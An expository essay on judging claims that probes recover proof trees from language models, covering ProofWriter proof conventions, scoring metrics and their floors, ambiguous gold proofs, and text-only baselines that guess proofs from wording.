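# Control tasks and baselines for judging claims that a proof tree was recovered from a language model

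## What it means to recover a proof tree from a language model

A language model can answer a deduction problem with one word, "true" or "false". Researchers have looked for the proof behind that answer in the numbers the model computes between reading the problem and answering. They train a probe, a small classifier, to predict some property of the proof from those numbers. When the probe's predictions for new problems form the correct proof, or something close to it, the researchers report that they have recovered the proof tree from the model.

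Recovering a proof tree is of interest because a model's answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained transformers (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) to judge whether a statement follows from a set of English facts and rules, and reported accuracy of up to 99%. A model might reach such a score by chaining the rules together, or by exploiting regularities in the wording of the problems. Asking the model to write out its reasoning doesn't settle which method it used, because the written reasoning may be a rationalization.

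Most of the evidence on proofs inside language models comes from two research efforts. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) reads proof trees from the attention weights of two older models, GPT-2 and the first LLaMA. Attention weights record how strongly a model draws on each earlier piece of the text. *From Chains to DAGs* (Zhong, He and Mesgarani, January 2026) instead uses hidden states, the lists of numbers by which a model represents each piece of text, and covers proofs that form graphs as well as trees. It probes for how deep a statement lies in the proof and how far apart two statements are. The revision, *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026), adds a probe for direct links between statements, rebuilds whole graphs from the three predictions and intervenes on the hidden states.

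### A small problem and its proof

Take a theory, meaning the facts and if-then rules that the input supplies, of seven statements:

- F1: Erin is cold.
- F2: Erin is kind.
- F3: Gary is green.
- R1: If someone is cold then they are rough.
- R2: If someone is rough then they are white.
- R3: If someone is kind then they are young.
- R4: If someone is green then they are white.

The question, Q, is whether Erin is white. She is, and the proof takes two steps. F1 meets the condition of R1, which gives "Erin is rough"; this meets the condition of R2, which gives "Erin is white". The other four statements are distractors, facts or rules that the proof does not use. Some are easier than others to mistake for part of the proof. F2 and R3 yield a valid conclusion, "Erin is young", but it is irrelevant to the question. R4 concludes that someone is white, but it applies only to someone who is green,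 and only Gary is green. If the question were "Gary is white", F3 and R4 would make up the proof and F1, R1 and R2 would be distractors, so the correct proof depends on the question as well as the theory.

F1, R1, R2 and Q come from an example problem in Hou and colleagues' paper. The original theory has 17 statements, and the four distractors above replace the other 14.

That problem comes from ProofWriter, the dataset that both research efforts use. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) built on an earlier facts-and-rules task by Clark and colleagues. A program generates small logic programs, works out what follows from them, and uses templates to turn the facts, rules and questions into English. The main part of the dataset has five sets of about 100,000 questions each, which require proofs of up to five steps. Some versions make a closed-world assumption, so anything unprovable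 counts as false ("Gary is rough" would be false in the example). Others label such statements "unknown".

Each provable question carries its proofs as annotations. The web page on which Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) released the data shows the notation, in which facts are "triples" and a percent sign attaches a conclusion to the rule that produced it. The Erin proof would read:

`(((triple1) -> (rule1 % int2))) -> (rule2 % int1) ; with int1 = Erin is white. ; int2 = Erin is rough.`

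Many questions have more than one proof, and some in the set with the deepest proofs have over 3,000. Hou and colleagues dropped every problem with multiple annotated trees, which keeps the target unambiguous but narrows the sample.

### Rules as nodes or rules as edges

A proof graph links the statements used in a proof to what follows from them. With the rules drawn as nodes, the gold proof (the annotated, correct one) of the Erin problem has three edges:

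F1 → R1 → R2 → Q

The arrow from R1 to R2 stands for "Erin is rough", which is not written in this drawing. *PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same convention for a system that outputs a proof along with its answer. Its graphs stop at the last rule, so the Erin proof would have two edges. Ending the graph in Q adds an edge for the last inference.

The alternative is to draw facts and derived conclusions as nodes and let the rules become the arrows between them. Zhong and colleagues do this, and the same proof becomes:

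Erin is cold → Erin is rough → Erin is white

ProofWriter's own format combines the two and alternates between facts and rules. The size of the same short proof therefore depends on the convention, and two conventions that agree on the size can still differ in what the nodes are:

| Convention | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as nodes, ending in the question | F1, R1, R2, Q | 3 |
| Rules as nodes, as in Saha and colleagues | F1, R1, R2 | 2 |
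| Rules as edges, as in Zhong and colleagues | "Erin is cold", "Erin is rough", "Erin is white" | 2 |
| Facts and rules alternating, as in Tafjord and colleagues | "Erin is cold", R1, "Erin is rough", R2, "Erin is white" | 4 |

Whether rules are nodes or edges changes what the probe has to do. With rules as nodes, every node except Q is a sentence of the input, and the probe must first select nodes, that is, decide which of the seven statements belong to the proof. With rules as edges, one of the nodes is "Erin is rough", which is not in the input. Zhong and colleagues supply it themselves. In their basic set-up, they append the text of one node at a time to the theory, run the model on the result, and read the hidden states over the appended words. Their probes thus start from the correct list of nodes and have to order and connect them, but not find them among distractors, so the two studies'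 scores measure different things.

Each drawing also loses information. If a second rule led from cold to rough, a graph with unlabelled arrows would not show which of the two rules the proof had used. When rules are nodes, a rule that fires twice still has only one node. Saha and colleagues show a proof with arrows running both ways between the same two rules. Hou and colleagues excluded problems whose proofs had such loops.

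A proof is a tree only if it uses no statement more than once. Zhong and colleagues give a ProofWriter problem whose proof is not a tree. "Fiona is cold" implies "Fiona is green", which implies that she is young. Being green and young implies that she is smart, and being smart implies that she is red. Being green and red implies that she is nice, which is the statement the problem asks about. "Fiona is green" is used in three inferences, including the last, so an arrow connects it directly to the conclusion. Node depth, which Hou and colleagues call height, is a statement's level in the graph, counted upward from the premises. Zhong and colleagues measure it along the longest path, so "Fiona is green" is four steps below the conclusion despite the direct arrow.

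### Attention weights, hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of often thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Attention moves information between tokens. To update one token, the model takes a weighted average over that token and the ones before it, using weights called attention weights. Each layer has many attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. Everything the model computes on a given input, including hidden states and attention weights, is called its activations.

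*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as training a classifier to predict a property from a model's representations. The researcher freezes the model, runs it on many problems, and stores the activations. They then fit the classifier to the known labels on some of the problems and score it on held-out ones. The review is largely a catalogue of the method's weaknesses.

An input of 100 tokens gives LLaMA millions of attention weights, too many to use them all. Hou and colleagues keep only the attention between the question and each statement, averaging over the heads and over the statement's tokens and taking the maximum over the question's tokens. For the Erin problem, this would leave one number per layer for each of the seven statements. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the most common label among the most similar training cases, then predicts whether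 each statement is useful and, if so, its height in the tree. The edges are inferred from the heights instead of being predicted directly, which is possible because the trees they consider have only one node at each level above the lowest.

Zhong and colleagues average the hidden states over each node's tokens into one vector **z**. They use very simple probes because a powerful one might solve the deduction problem by itself. The depth probe computes a weighted sum, **w**·**z**, with the weights **w** trained to give deeper nodes higher values. The probes for distance and for direct links apply a weighted sum to the absolute difference between two nodes' vectors. A decoding step then draws arrows from shallower to deeper nodes where the predictions favour a link.

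### Decoded, computed, used

The word "recovered" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the proof from the model's activations. For the Erin problem, this means the probe correctly identifies F1, R1 and R2 and their order. A stronger claim is that the model computed the proof by applying R1 to F1, reaching some internal equivalent of "Erin is rough", and applying R2 to that. The strongest claim is that the model uses the result, so changing its internal equivalent of "Erin is rough" would change its answer.

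These are distinct even in the small example. A model might derive "Erin is young" from F2 and R3 but never use it to answer the question, which would be computation without use. It might also reach the right answer by another route. Hou and colleagues note that one can first merge R1 and R2 into "If someone is cold then they are white" and then apply this new rule to F1. This route uses the same three statements, but it never derives "Erin is rough", and the order of the tree is different. Since they could not tell which route a model takes, they kept only ProofWriter problems with trees of depth 0 or 1, about 70% of the data. That filter would exclude the Erin question but keep "Gary is white", which needs one fact and one rule. Their ProofWriter scores therefore concern proofs with at most one rule and give little support to a claim about multi-step reasoning (their number-finding task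 for GPT-2 is separate).

A correct answer does not guarantee a correct proof either. Tafjord and colleagues trained a model to write an answer and its proof together on problems of up to three steps, then tested it on problems that need five. In the open-world version, it answered 93.7% of them correctly and wrote a correct proof for 35.1%. This gap is suggestive at most, because a model may fail to write down a derivation it carried out, but a gap this large makes it hard to infer the proof from the answer.

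Outside deduction, a probe can sometimes read information that the model fails to act on. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one condition, a linear probe on the last layer picked the right answer on 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate. Conversely, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments by Nadaf in which, for 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector to the activations steered the output although three decoding methods had failed to read the answer. A probe's success or failure therefore does not settle whether the model uses the information. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) accordingly presents its own probe results as "accessibility rather than use".

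Both studies of proof trees recognize the gap. Hou and colleagues concede that a model might encode the tree by accident, and Zhong and colleagues ask whether the graph is "merely passively decodable". Both then intervene on the model, which gives the right kind of evidence for the third claim.

### Why decoding alone proves little

A short program can find the Erin proof without any neural network. It starts from "Erin is white" and looks for a matching fact. Finding none, it looks for rules that conclude "white" and finds R2 and R4. R4 requires "Erin is green", which is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule, so that branch fails. R2 requires "Erin is rough", which R1 derives from "Erin is cold", and that is fact F1. The program returns F1, R1 and R2. It only needs to match words because ProofWriter's main sets use templated English. Software also produced the dataset's annotations.

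The proof y is a function of the input text x, y = g(x), and so are the activations h of a fixed model, h = f(x). The activations cannot hold more information about the proof than the text does, since the text determines the proof completely. If the text can be reconstructed from the activations, then some probe can reconstruct x from h, apply g, and output the proof with perfect accuracy. This is true even if the model merely stores the words, so the presence of the information in the activations is no evidence that the model computed the proof.

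Restricting the probe to a weighted sum, or to a few numbers per statement, makes this less likely, because such a probe cannot run the program above. It can still pick up cues that correlate with the right answer. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) gives an example with a simpler target. Linear probes distinguished a model's supposed modes of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance when the analysis removed everything in the hidden states that was predictable from the source of the problem, the number of answer options and the length of the response. A proof is a more intricate label than a mode of reasoning, so a perfect score would be harder to get from surface features alone. A partial score, which is what probes for proof trees usually achieve, would be much easier to get from them.

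## Scoring a recovered proof: exact match, edge scores and depth

Suppose a probe for the Erin problem returns F1 → R1 → R4 → Q, with R4, the rule about green people, in place of R2. Two of its three statements and one of its three edges are correct. This graph scores 86%, 67%, 33% or 0%, depending on the metric, and on the metric that gives 86%, an empty graph would score higher. Interpreting such a score requires knowing the metric's floor, which is the score a predictor can reach without using any information from the problem.

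### Definitions and floors

Most of the metrics are ratios computed from three counts. Let g be the number of items in the gold proof, p the number the probe predicts, and c the number of predicted items that are correct. The items are statements for node selection and edges for the edge scores. Precision is c/p and recall is c/g. Their harmonic mean, called F1 (unrelated to the fact labelled F1), is 2c/(p + g).

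Edge accuracy counts decisions instead. For every pair of nodes the probe decides whether an edge joins them, and accuracy is the share of pairs that it gets right. The Erin problem has 8 nodes (seven statements and Q), which make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and 3 of these pairs are edges. Exact proof match is 1 if the graph has all the right nodes and edges and no others, and 0 otherwise. Researchers report its average over problems. Ignoring the direction of edges, the scores are:

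| Metric | Formula | F1 → R1 → R4 → Q | Predictor that ignores the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node selection F1 | 2c / (p + g), over statements | 66.7% | 60.0% (select all seven) |
| Edge accuracy | correctly decided pairs / all pairs | 85.7% | 89.3% (no edges) |
| Edge precision | c / p, over edges | 33.3% | 10.7% (join every pair) |
| Edge recall | c / g, over edges | 33.3% | 100% (join every pair) |
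| Edge F1 | 2c / (p + g), over edges | 33.3% | 0% (no edges), 19.4% (join every pair) |
| Exact proof match | 1 if everything is right, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% (either strategy) |

Edge accuracy is close to useless here. The graph with R4 misses two edges and adds two false ones, so it gets 24 of 28 pairs right, while the empty graph misses only three edges and gets 25 right. Longer theories make this worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements while the proof stays the same size. In the original 17-statement version of the Erin problem, predicting no edges would score 98.0%.

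Edge F1 avoids this, since pairs that the probe correctly leaves unjoined don't enter the formula, but a probe that joins every pair still scores above zero. If a share d of all pairs are edges, it scores 2d/(1 + d). That is 19.4% on all eight nodes of the Erin problem, but 66.7% if the probe only has to connect the four gold nodes, because three of their six pairs are edges. An edge F1 of 70% would therefore be a strong result on all eight nodes, but only slightly better than joining every pair of gold nodes.

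The score also depends on how a study averages across proofs. Zhong and colleagues compute edge F1 for each graph and then take the mean, so a proof with one edge counts as much as a proof with nine. If a probe gets the one-edge proof right and predicts nine edges for the larger proof, three of them correctly, the mean F1 is 67%. Pooling the edges from both proofs before computing F1 would give 40%.

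For depth, the usual score is Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and gold orders of the nodes. For n nodes without ties it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is now the difference between a node's predicted and gold rank. With ties, it is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. The score is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse, and a random order averages 0. But 0 is too low a baseline, because on the chain F1, R1, R2, Q, a predictor that ranks Q deepest and ties the other three scores 0.77. Scores on small graphs are also noisy, since a random order of three nodes has a one in six chance of scoring 1.

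A perfect depth correlation also doesn't determine the proof's edges. Deleting the direct arrow from "Fiona is green" to the conclusion of the Fiona proof would change no node's depth, so a depth probe can't detect that arrow. Two premises of the same rule usually have no directed path between them, and so no gold distance. Zhong and colleagues leave such pairs out when they score the distance probe, so a high distance correlation doesn't show whether the probe can separate unconnected statements from connected ones.

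### Macro-averaged F1 when few statements are useful

Hou and colleagues score node selection with macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for the classes "useful" and "not useful". This protects against rewarding a method that always gives the common answer, but it also changes the baseline score to an unfamiliar value.

In a theory of 24 statements whose proof uses one fact and one rule, always answering "not useful" is right for 22 of the 24, an accuracy of 91.7%. F1 for the class "not useful" is 2 × 22 / (24 + 22) = 95.7%, F1 for "useful" is 0, and the macro average is 47.8%. Picking two statements at random scores slightly higher, at about 50%. A predictor whose guesses are unrelated to the right answers can expect at most 50% over a large test set, whatever the share of useful statements, so the metric's working range is roughly 50% to 100%.

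At 24 statements, Hou and colleagues' probe scored 53.25% on LLaMA with four worked examples in the prompt and 57.34% on a fine-tuned LLaMA. The second figure looks like a bit more than half right, but it is only seven points above blind guessing. With 4 statements, where half are useful, the same two set-ups reached 79.24% and 80.49%. (For their main results they rescale the scores against an untrained model, partly to make them easier to interpret.)

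### From right edges to right proofs

Exact match requires every decision about a proof to be right, so it falls quickly as proofs grow. If a probe made each decision independently with 95% accuracy, it would exactly recover 60% of proofs that require ten decisions (0.95¹⁰) and 36% of those that require twenty.

In practice, errors cluster in the same problems. One wrong statement makes several edges wrong. For example, confusing R4 with R2 caused four errors in the 28 pair decisions. Problems also differ in difficulty. If a probe is right 100% of the time on half of the problems and 90% of the time on the other half, its average accuracy is 95%, but it gets every decision right on 67% of problems if each has ten decisions, and on 56% if each has twenty. Clustering leaves more problems with no errors, so exact match is higher than it would be with independent errors at the same average accuracy.

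Exact match can be at most 95%, which the probe would reach if it got every decision wrong on 5% of problems and every decision right on the rest. Exact match can also be lower than it would be with independent errors, if the errors are spread more evenly across problems than chance would spread them. Suppose every problem had one hard step and the probe failed only there. At 95% average accuracy, half of the proofs would be wrong if each had ten decisions, and all of them would be wrong if each had twenty. For twenty decisions, an average accuracy of 95% is therefore compatible with any exact match from 0% to 95%, so readers can't determine exact match from a study that reports only the average.

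In systems that write out proofs, edge errors seem to cluster in some of the proofs. Saha and colleagues found that PRover got 6 out of 7 edges right on average on proofs of depth 5. If errors were independent at that rate, about 34% of seven-edge proofs would be exactly right, but 65.1% of the depth-5 proofs were. The comparison is rough because "6 out of 7" is a rounded average, proofs vary in size, and PRover got credit for matching any one of several gold proofs. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap that large to rounding alone.

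### How proof-generation research scored its proofs

Researchers who train models to output proofs have faced the same choice of metric, and they mostly chose strict ones. Saha and colleagues defined four scores for PRover:

- node accuracy, the share of problems with exactly the right set of nodes
- edge accuracy, the share with exactly the right set of edges
- proof accuracy, the share with both
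- full accuracy, the share with the right proof and the right answer

Their "edge accuracy" is therefore an all-or-nothing score for a whole graph, a different measure from the share of pairs, on which an empty graph scored well above. For the same proofs, edge accuracy is 65.1% in the first sense and something like 86% or more in the second. At depth 5, the model answered 99.3% of the questions correctly, but node accuracy was 76.0% and the other three scores were all 65.1%.

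Tafjord and colleagues used the same strict standard for ProofWriter's proofs. When they compared it with PRover, they ignored intermediate conclusions, which PRover doesn't generate. ProofWriter got 96.2% of proofs exactly right and PRover got 87.1%. At depth 5, the figures were 86.4% and 65.1%.

Overall exact-match scores depend heavily on the mix of problems, so they are hard to interpret without a breakdown by depth. A later version of their test set has about 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5, plus 8,000 questions that have no proof, for which the correct output is "None". A system that always wrote "None" would score about 40%. Under the closed-world assumption, one of their models, trained on proofs of up to three steps, scored 88.9% overall but 27.4% at depth 5.

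Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, scored the parts of a proof separately. Their dataset, EntailmentBank, contains 1,840 trees that trained annotators built for grade-school science questions. A tree starts from sentences given in the input (the leaves), combines them into new sentences (the intermediates), and ends in the answer. They report three pairs of scores:

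- For leaves, they compare the sentences that the predicted tree uses with those in the gold tree.
- For steps, they check whether each inference has exactly the right inputs. This is stricter than edge F1, since one wrong input out of three makes the whole step wrong.
- For intermediates, they check whether the new sentences mean the same as the gold ones, using an automatic similarity measure with a cut-off that they chose on hand-labelled pairs.

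Each pair consists of an F1 score and an "AllCorrect" score, which is 1 only if F1 is perfect for that tree. An overall AllCorrect score is 1 only if all three parts are perfect. *METGEN* (2022) and *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) kept these metrics, so several papers now report both the partial and the strict score.

The gap between them is often very wide:

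| Task | Score on the parts | Everything correct |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, edges of depth-5 proofs | about 86% | 65.1% |
| Tafjord and colleagues, listing all implications of a theory | 94.5% F1 | 44.6% |
| Dalvi and colleagues, leaves, with distractors | 89.1% F1 | 48.8% |
| Dalvi and colleagues, intermediates, with distractors | 66.2% F1 | 31.5% |
| Dalvi and colleagues, leaves, from a full corpus | 39.9% F1 | 3.8% |

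The figures from Tafjord and colleagues are for sets of conclusions rather than proofs, but the same arithmetic applies to proofs. The theories in that test have almost ten implications on average, so a model can miss one and still get a high F1 while failing exact match on the whole set.

The gap is smaller for steps. When Dalvi and colleagues gave their model only the gold leaves, it scored 51.5% F1 on steps and got every step right in 38.2% of trees. Trees have about three steps each, so if errors were independent, about 14% of trees would have every step right. Part of the difference arises because half the trees have only one or two steps, and the rest again looks like clustering of errors.

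Exact match is not always the right metric for probes. A probe that recovers six of seven edges on every problem has found a lot of structure, yet it scores 0% on exact match. But the claim that "the proof can be recovered" is about whole proofs, so supporting it requires exact match. Edge F1 supports the weaker claim that many of the edges can be recovered. Reporting both metrics lets readers see which claim holds.

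### What the decoder starts with

The decoder, which turns a probe's predictions into a graph, may start from the whole theory, the gold nodes alone, or the gold nodes in their correct order. This starting point matters at least as much as the choice of metric.

The Erin proof without its final Q is a chain of three nodes, F1 → R1 → R2. The number of graphs that a decoder has to choose from is:

| What the decoder receives | If it knows that the proof is a chain | If any graph without loops is possible |
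|---|---|---|
| All seven statements, and the fact that the proof uses three | 210 | 875 |
| The three gold statements | 6 | 25 |
| The three gold statements in order | 1 | 8 |

In the top row, there are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways to choose and order three statements. If the length of the proof were also unknown, there would be 13,699 possible chains. Giving the decoder the gold statements leaves only their 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, which raises the chance that a random guess is exactly right from 0.5% to 17%. A random order of the gold statements would also score 33% edge F1 on average, or 67% if direction is ignored. If the decoder is given both the statements and their order, the whole chain is already determined.

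Assumptions about the shape of a proof narrow the choice in the same way. The decoder used by Zhong and colleagues works on gold nodes and gives every node except the last at least one outgoing edge. If the order were known, this would cut the 8 graphs in the bottom row to 3. Saha and colleagues measured the effect of such constraints in PRover, which had to produce connected graphs with no edges leading into facts. Without the constraints in training and decoding, proof accuracy fell from 87.1% to 81.9%, even though the model selected nodes slightly better. So about five points of the score came from knowledge the designers had built in. Using such knowledge is fine as long as any baseline gets the same decoder.

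Selecting the statements in a proof is often harder than placing them in the tree. For 24-statement theories, Hou and colleagues report a score of 53.25% for finding the useful statements with four-shot LLaMA. A second classifier, given the gold statements, predicted their heights with a macro F1 of 90.51%. In a proof with one fact and one rule, that second task only requires telling which of the two sentences is at the bottom. Reporting only the 90.51% would greatly overstate how well the tree can be recovered from the model.

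Dalvi and colleagues' results show how the information in the input affects particular scores. When the input contained only the gold leaves, their model scored 99.0% F1 on leaves, which is little evidence that it could select leaves well, because it had hardly any way to choose wrong ones. After they added distractors up to a total of 30 sentences, leaf F1 fell to 89.1%, and the share of trees with exactly the right leaves fell from 89.4% to 48.8%. The share of perfect trees fell less, from 35.3% to 25.6%, presumably because many of the trees with wrong leaves would have had errors in their steps anyway.

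### Problems with more than one right proof

So far each problem has had one gold proof. If we add an eighth statement to the Erin theory, F4 ("Erin is rough"), the question has two proofs, F1 → R1 → R2 → Q and F4 → R2 → Q. If the annotators recorded only the longer one, a probe that returned the shorter one would get an edge F1 of 40% and an exact match of 0, even though its proof is correct.

*multiPRover* (Saha, Yadav and Bansal, 2021) reports that about 13% of questions in the dataset used to train PRover have more than one proof. The share rises with depth, from 7.2% at depth 0 to 23.1% at depth 5.

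The simplest remedy is to drop these problems, as Hou and colleagues did, but this makes the sample easier because deep problems are dropped more often than shallow ones.

PRover and ProofWriter were scored as correct when their proof matched any gold proof. This rule keeps every problem in the evaluation and, if the annotations are complete, penalizes no valid proof. It also raises the score expected from guessing, since a guess on a problem with ten gold proofs has ten chances to be right. And it can give credit for less reasoning than the problem seems to require. The *multiPRover* paper shows a question with two long proofs and one that consists of a single fact from the theory, and PRover returned the single fact. For a claim about multi-step reasoning, such a problem should probably count as depth 0.

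A third option is to compute edge F1 against every gold proof and keep the highest value. This gives partial credit to a probe that mixes two proofs. Suppose the probe returns all of F1 → R1 → R2 → Q and also the edge F4 → R2, as it might well do if the model attends to both proofs. Exact match against any gold proof would give 0, while the best-match edge F1 is 86%. However, taking the maximum over many candidates inflates the score. For the ProofWriter questions with thousands of gold proofs, almost any plausible chain will resemble one of them, so a baseline needs to be scored by its best match too.

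*MultiPRover* sets the harder task of finding all the proofs. It computes precision over the predicted proofs and recall over the gold ones, and its full accuracy requires the right answer and the complete set of proofs. Under this standard the original PRover, which outputs one proof per question, scored 81.2%, compared with 87.1% when any match was enough. A variant that always output three proofs had 86.7% recall, 33.3% precision and zero full accuracy. (The paper's "edge F1" is again computed over whole edge sets, so it isn't comparable with edge F1 as defined here.) Requiring every proof seems too demanding for probes, since a model needs only one to answer the question.

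All of these remedies assume that someone has listed the valid proofs. That assumption fails when the same statements can be combined in different orders. If a model merges R1 and R2 first, as Hou and colleagues worried it might, the tree becomes R1 → R2 → F1 → Q. Compared with the annotated tree, this valid alternative gets an edge F1 score of 33% and a depth correlation of 0.4. ProofWriter's annotations can't help, because they always apply rules to facts and never to other rules. One could add the missing trees by hand for short proofs, but the number of possible trees grows fast. A fact and two chained rules allow 2 trees, a fact and three rules allow 5, and a fact and five rules allow 42.

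Dalvi and colleagues measured a similar problem. If the gold tree draws a conclusion from three sentences in one step, and the model first combines two of them and then adds the third, the model scores 100% on leaves and 0% on steps. Human raters judged 50 trees that the model built from the gold leaves and accepted 58% as fully correct. The automatic comparison was too strict, accepting only about 35%.

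Hou and colleagues' depth limit avoids the question of order but leaves little reasoning to study. It keeps 36,314 of the 51,182 problems in their cleaned test set. Two thirds of these have depth 0, where the model only has to find the relevant statement. The other 12,044 have depth 1 and require the model to apply a rule, and their proofs are too short for the order of steps to be ambiguous.

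## How much of the proof the input text gives away

Short proofs also tend to be easy to guess from the wording of a problem. If the question is "Gary is green" and the theory states that Gary is green, finding the proof only requires finding the identical sentence. A text-only baseline measures how well such guessing works. It predicts the proof from features of the input text without using the model's activations, so its successes are not evidence about the model. It usually scores well above the floors in the previous section, which came from predictors that ignored the problem.

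### Four baselines for the Erin problem

The crudest baseline for the Erin problem matches adjectives and does no logic. It draws an arrow whenever a fact's adjective, or the conclusion of a rule, also appears in a rule's condition or in the question. The result has six edges:

F1 → R1, F2 → R3, F3 → R4, R1 → R2, R2 → Q, R4 → Q

The six edges include all three edges of the gold proof, so edge F1 is 2 × 3 / (6 + 3) = 67%. This is twice the score of the probe that confused R4 with R2 in the previous section.

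Three refinements remove the wrong edges one at a time. The first keeps only edges on a path to the question, which removes F2 → R3 because nothing in the theory follows from being young. The second accepts only facts about the person in the question, which removes F3 → R4. The third repeatedly drops rules whose conditions have no support until none remain. This removes R4, which needs someone to be green, because nothing supports that condition without Gary's fact.

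The table gives the edge F1 after each refinement, for the original question and for two variations on it:

| Baseline | Edges drawn for "Erin is white" | "Erin is white" | The same, without R4 | "Gary is white" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match adjectives | 6 | 67% | 86% | 50% |
| Also keep only paths to the question | 5 | 75% | 100% | 57% |
| Also require facts to name the right person | 4 | 86% | 100% | 67% |
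| Also drop unsupported rules | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last baseline uses backward chaining, the same method as the short program in the first section. It always scores 100%, so requiring a probe to beat it would be pointless. But a text-only baseline can show which operations are enough to reach a given score. If a probe scored 70% on problems like this one, matching adjectives and discarding dead ends would do as well. A score of 95% would be harder to dismiss, because no baseline in the table reaches it without checking whether the rules' conditions hold.

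How hard a problem is for these baselines depends on its distractors. Without R4, only one rule concludes that someone is white, and following the adjectives back from the question recovers the exact proof. The baselines score lower on "Gary is white", even though its proof is shorter, because its distractors include a chain (F1, R1 and R2) that proves someone else is white. Two datasets with proofs of the same length can therefore differ greatly in how much of the proof the text gives away.

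The baseline's score also depends on which nodes the decoder starts from. If the baseline is given only the gold nodes F1, R1, R2 and Q, matching adjectives produces exactly the three correct edges. A probe that starts from the same nodes would need a perfect score on this problem to tie with word matching.

### Cues in wording and layout

Matching adjectives uses the content of the statements. Some cues are simpler still, and a researcher can test each of them with a predictor of one line:

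| Cue | Simplest predictor | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Words that mark a rule | A statement with "If", "people" or "things" is a rule | Node depth in one-step proofs |
| Overlap with the question | Select statements that share a name or adjective with the question | Node selection |
| Sentence order | Rank statements by their position in the theory | Node depth, and edges between neighbours |
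| Number of distractors | Guess from the number of statements | Node selection and the depth of the proof |
| Verbatim repetition | A node is a premise if its sentence occurs in the theory | Node depth, when derived conclusions are nodes |

The first cue bears directly on the attention study because, in the one-step proofs that Hou and colleagues used, predicting the height of a useful statement amounts to telling facts from rules. In the ProofWriter theory with the question about Fiona, only four of the nine rules contain the word "If", and the others have forms such as "Nice people are smart". Searching for either "If" or "people" picks out all nine rules and none of the 14 facts. With "things" as a third keyword, the search separates rules from facts without error in every complete ProofWriter theory that Tafjord and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues print.

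On one-step proofs, such a keyword test should come close to 100%, while the attention probe of Hou and colleagues reached 90.51% with 24 statements. Their probe has no access to the words, but attention may well respond to an opening "If" regardless of the sentence's role in the proof. Length could also matter, since they average attention over a statement's tokens. In the Fiona theory, every fact has three words and the rules have between four and twelve.

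Overlap with the question is most useful for the shortest proofs. When a question restates a known fact, ProofWriter's gold proof is that fact alone. Searching for the question's sentence, with or without "not", should then recover the exact proof. Most problems in the attention study have depth 0 and are of this kind.

Overlap still helps with one-step proofs. For the question "Gary is white", selecting every statement that mentions Gary or "white" gives F3, R2 and R4, a node selection F1 of 80%. On the two-step Erin proof, the same method selects F1, F2, R2 and R4 but misses R1, which shares neither a name nor an adjective with the question. It scores 57%, slightly below the 60% for selecting all seven statements. The depth limit in the attention study therefore keeps the problems where overlap helps most.

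Whether sentence order is a cue to the proof depends on the dataset. Tafjord and colleagues state no rule for ordering facts and rules in ProofWriter, and their printed examples vary. One starts with the facts, one starts with the rules, and one mixes them. A rule's position in the theory also shows no consistent relation to its place in the proof. The rank correlation between the two is 1.0 for their example about Charlie, −0.4 for one about a lion and −0.6 for the Fiona problem. Three examples are too few to rule out a modest average correlation, so anyone who probes statements where they appear in the input should compute it for the full sample.

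In another widely used dataset, sentence order can perfectly reveal proof depth. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, which generates problems from a chain of categories such as cat, carnivore, mammal and vertebrate. A typical question is whether Fae, who is a cat, is not herbivorous. The program writes out the categories either from the bottom of the chain up, which matches the order of steps in the gold proof, or from the top down, which reverses it. Ranking the proof's rules by position therefore gives a correlation with depth of 1 on bottom-up problems and −1 on top-down ones. Transformers represent token positions, so a probe that reads hidden states at the original sentences could learn position instead of depth. Mixing the two orders, or shuffling the sentences, would prevent this.

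Saparov and He also add distractor sentences to stop models from guessing answers by shortcuts, but the proof can still be easy to find. In their printed Fae example, only one rule concludes that something is not herbivorous, and only one concludes that something is a carnivore. Following the words back from the question therefore gives the exact proof, as it did for Erin without R4. The design makes this likely because each category in the chain has at most one subcategory, so a backward search never has to choose between categories. To make the proof harder to read off, a distractor would need to share a conclusion with a rule in the proof, as R4 does.

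Their results also show that a proof can be easy to find in the text even when a model has trouble finding it. The best model in their 2022 experiments, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, fell to chance on five-step problems about invented categories in top-down order. In most of its failed proofs, the first mistake was a valid but unhelpful step. The model often had several rules to choose from when it worked forward from a fact, whereas a word search that starts at the question usually has only one.

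A score means less when the input contains few distractors. When Hou and colleagues gave their model two statements for a one-step proof, node selection was automatically perfect because both statements were useful. The size of a theory may also hint at the depth of the proof. Under the closed-world assumption, theories in ProofWriter's shallowest set have 1.0 implications on average, while those in its deepest set average 9.8 and always have at least five. If a study pools these sets, a predictor can estimate depth by recognizing theories with many implications, without looking for a proof.

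### Why balancing the dataset is not enough

One response is to build a dataset in which the cues carry no information. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tried this for one cue and found that doing it for several quickly becomes impractical. They studied true-or-false answers rather than proofs. Their results come from BERT, a transformer from 2018, but their argument about the data does not depend on the model.

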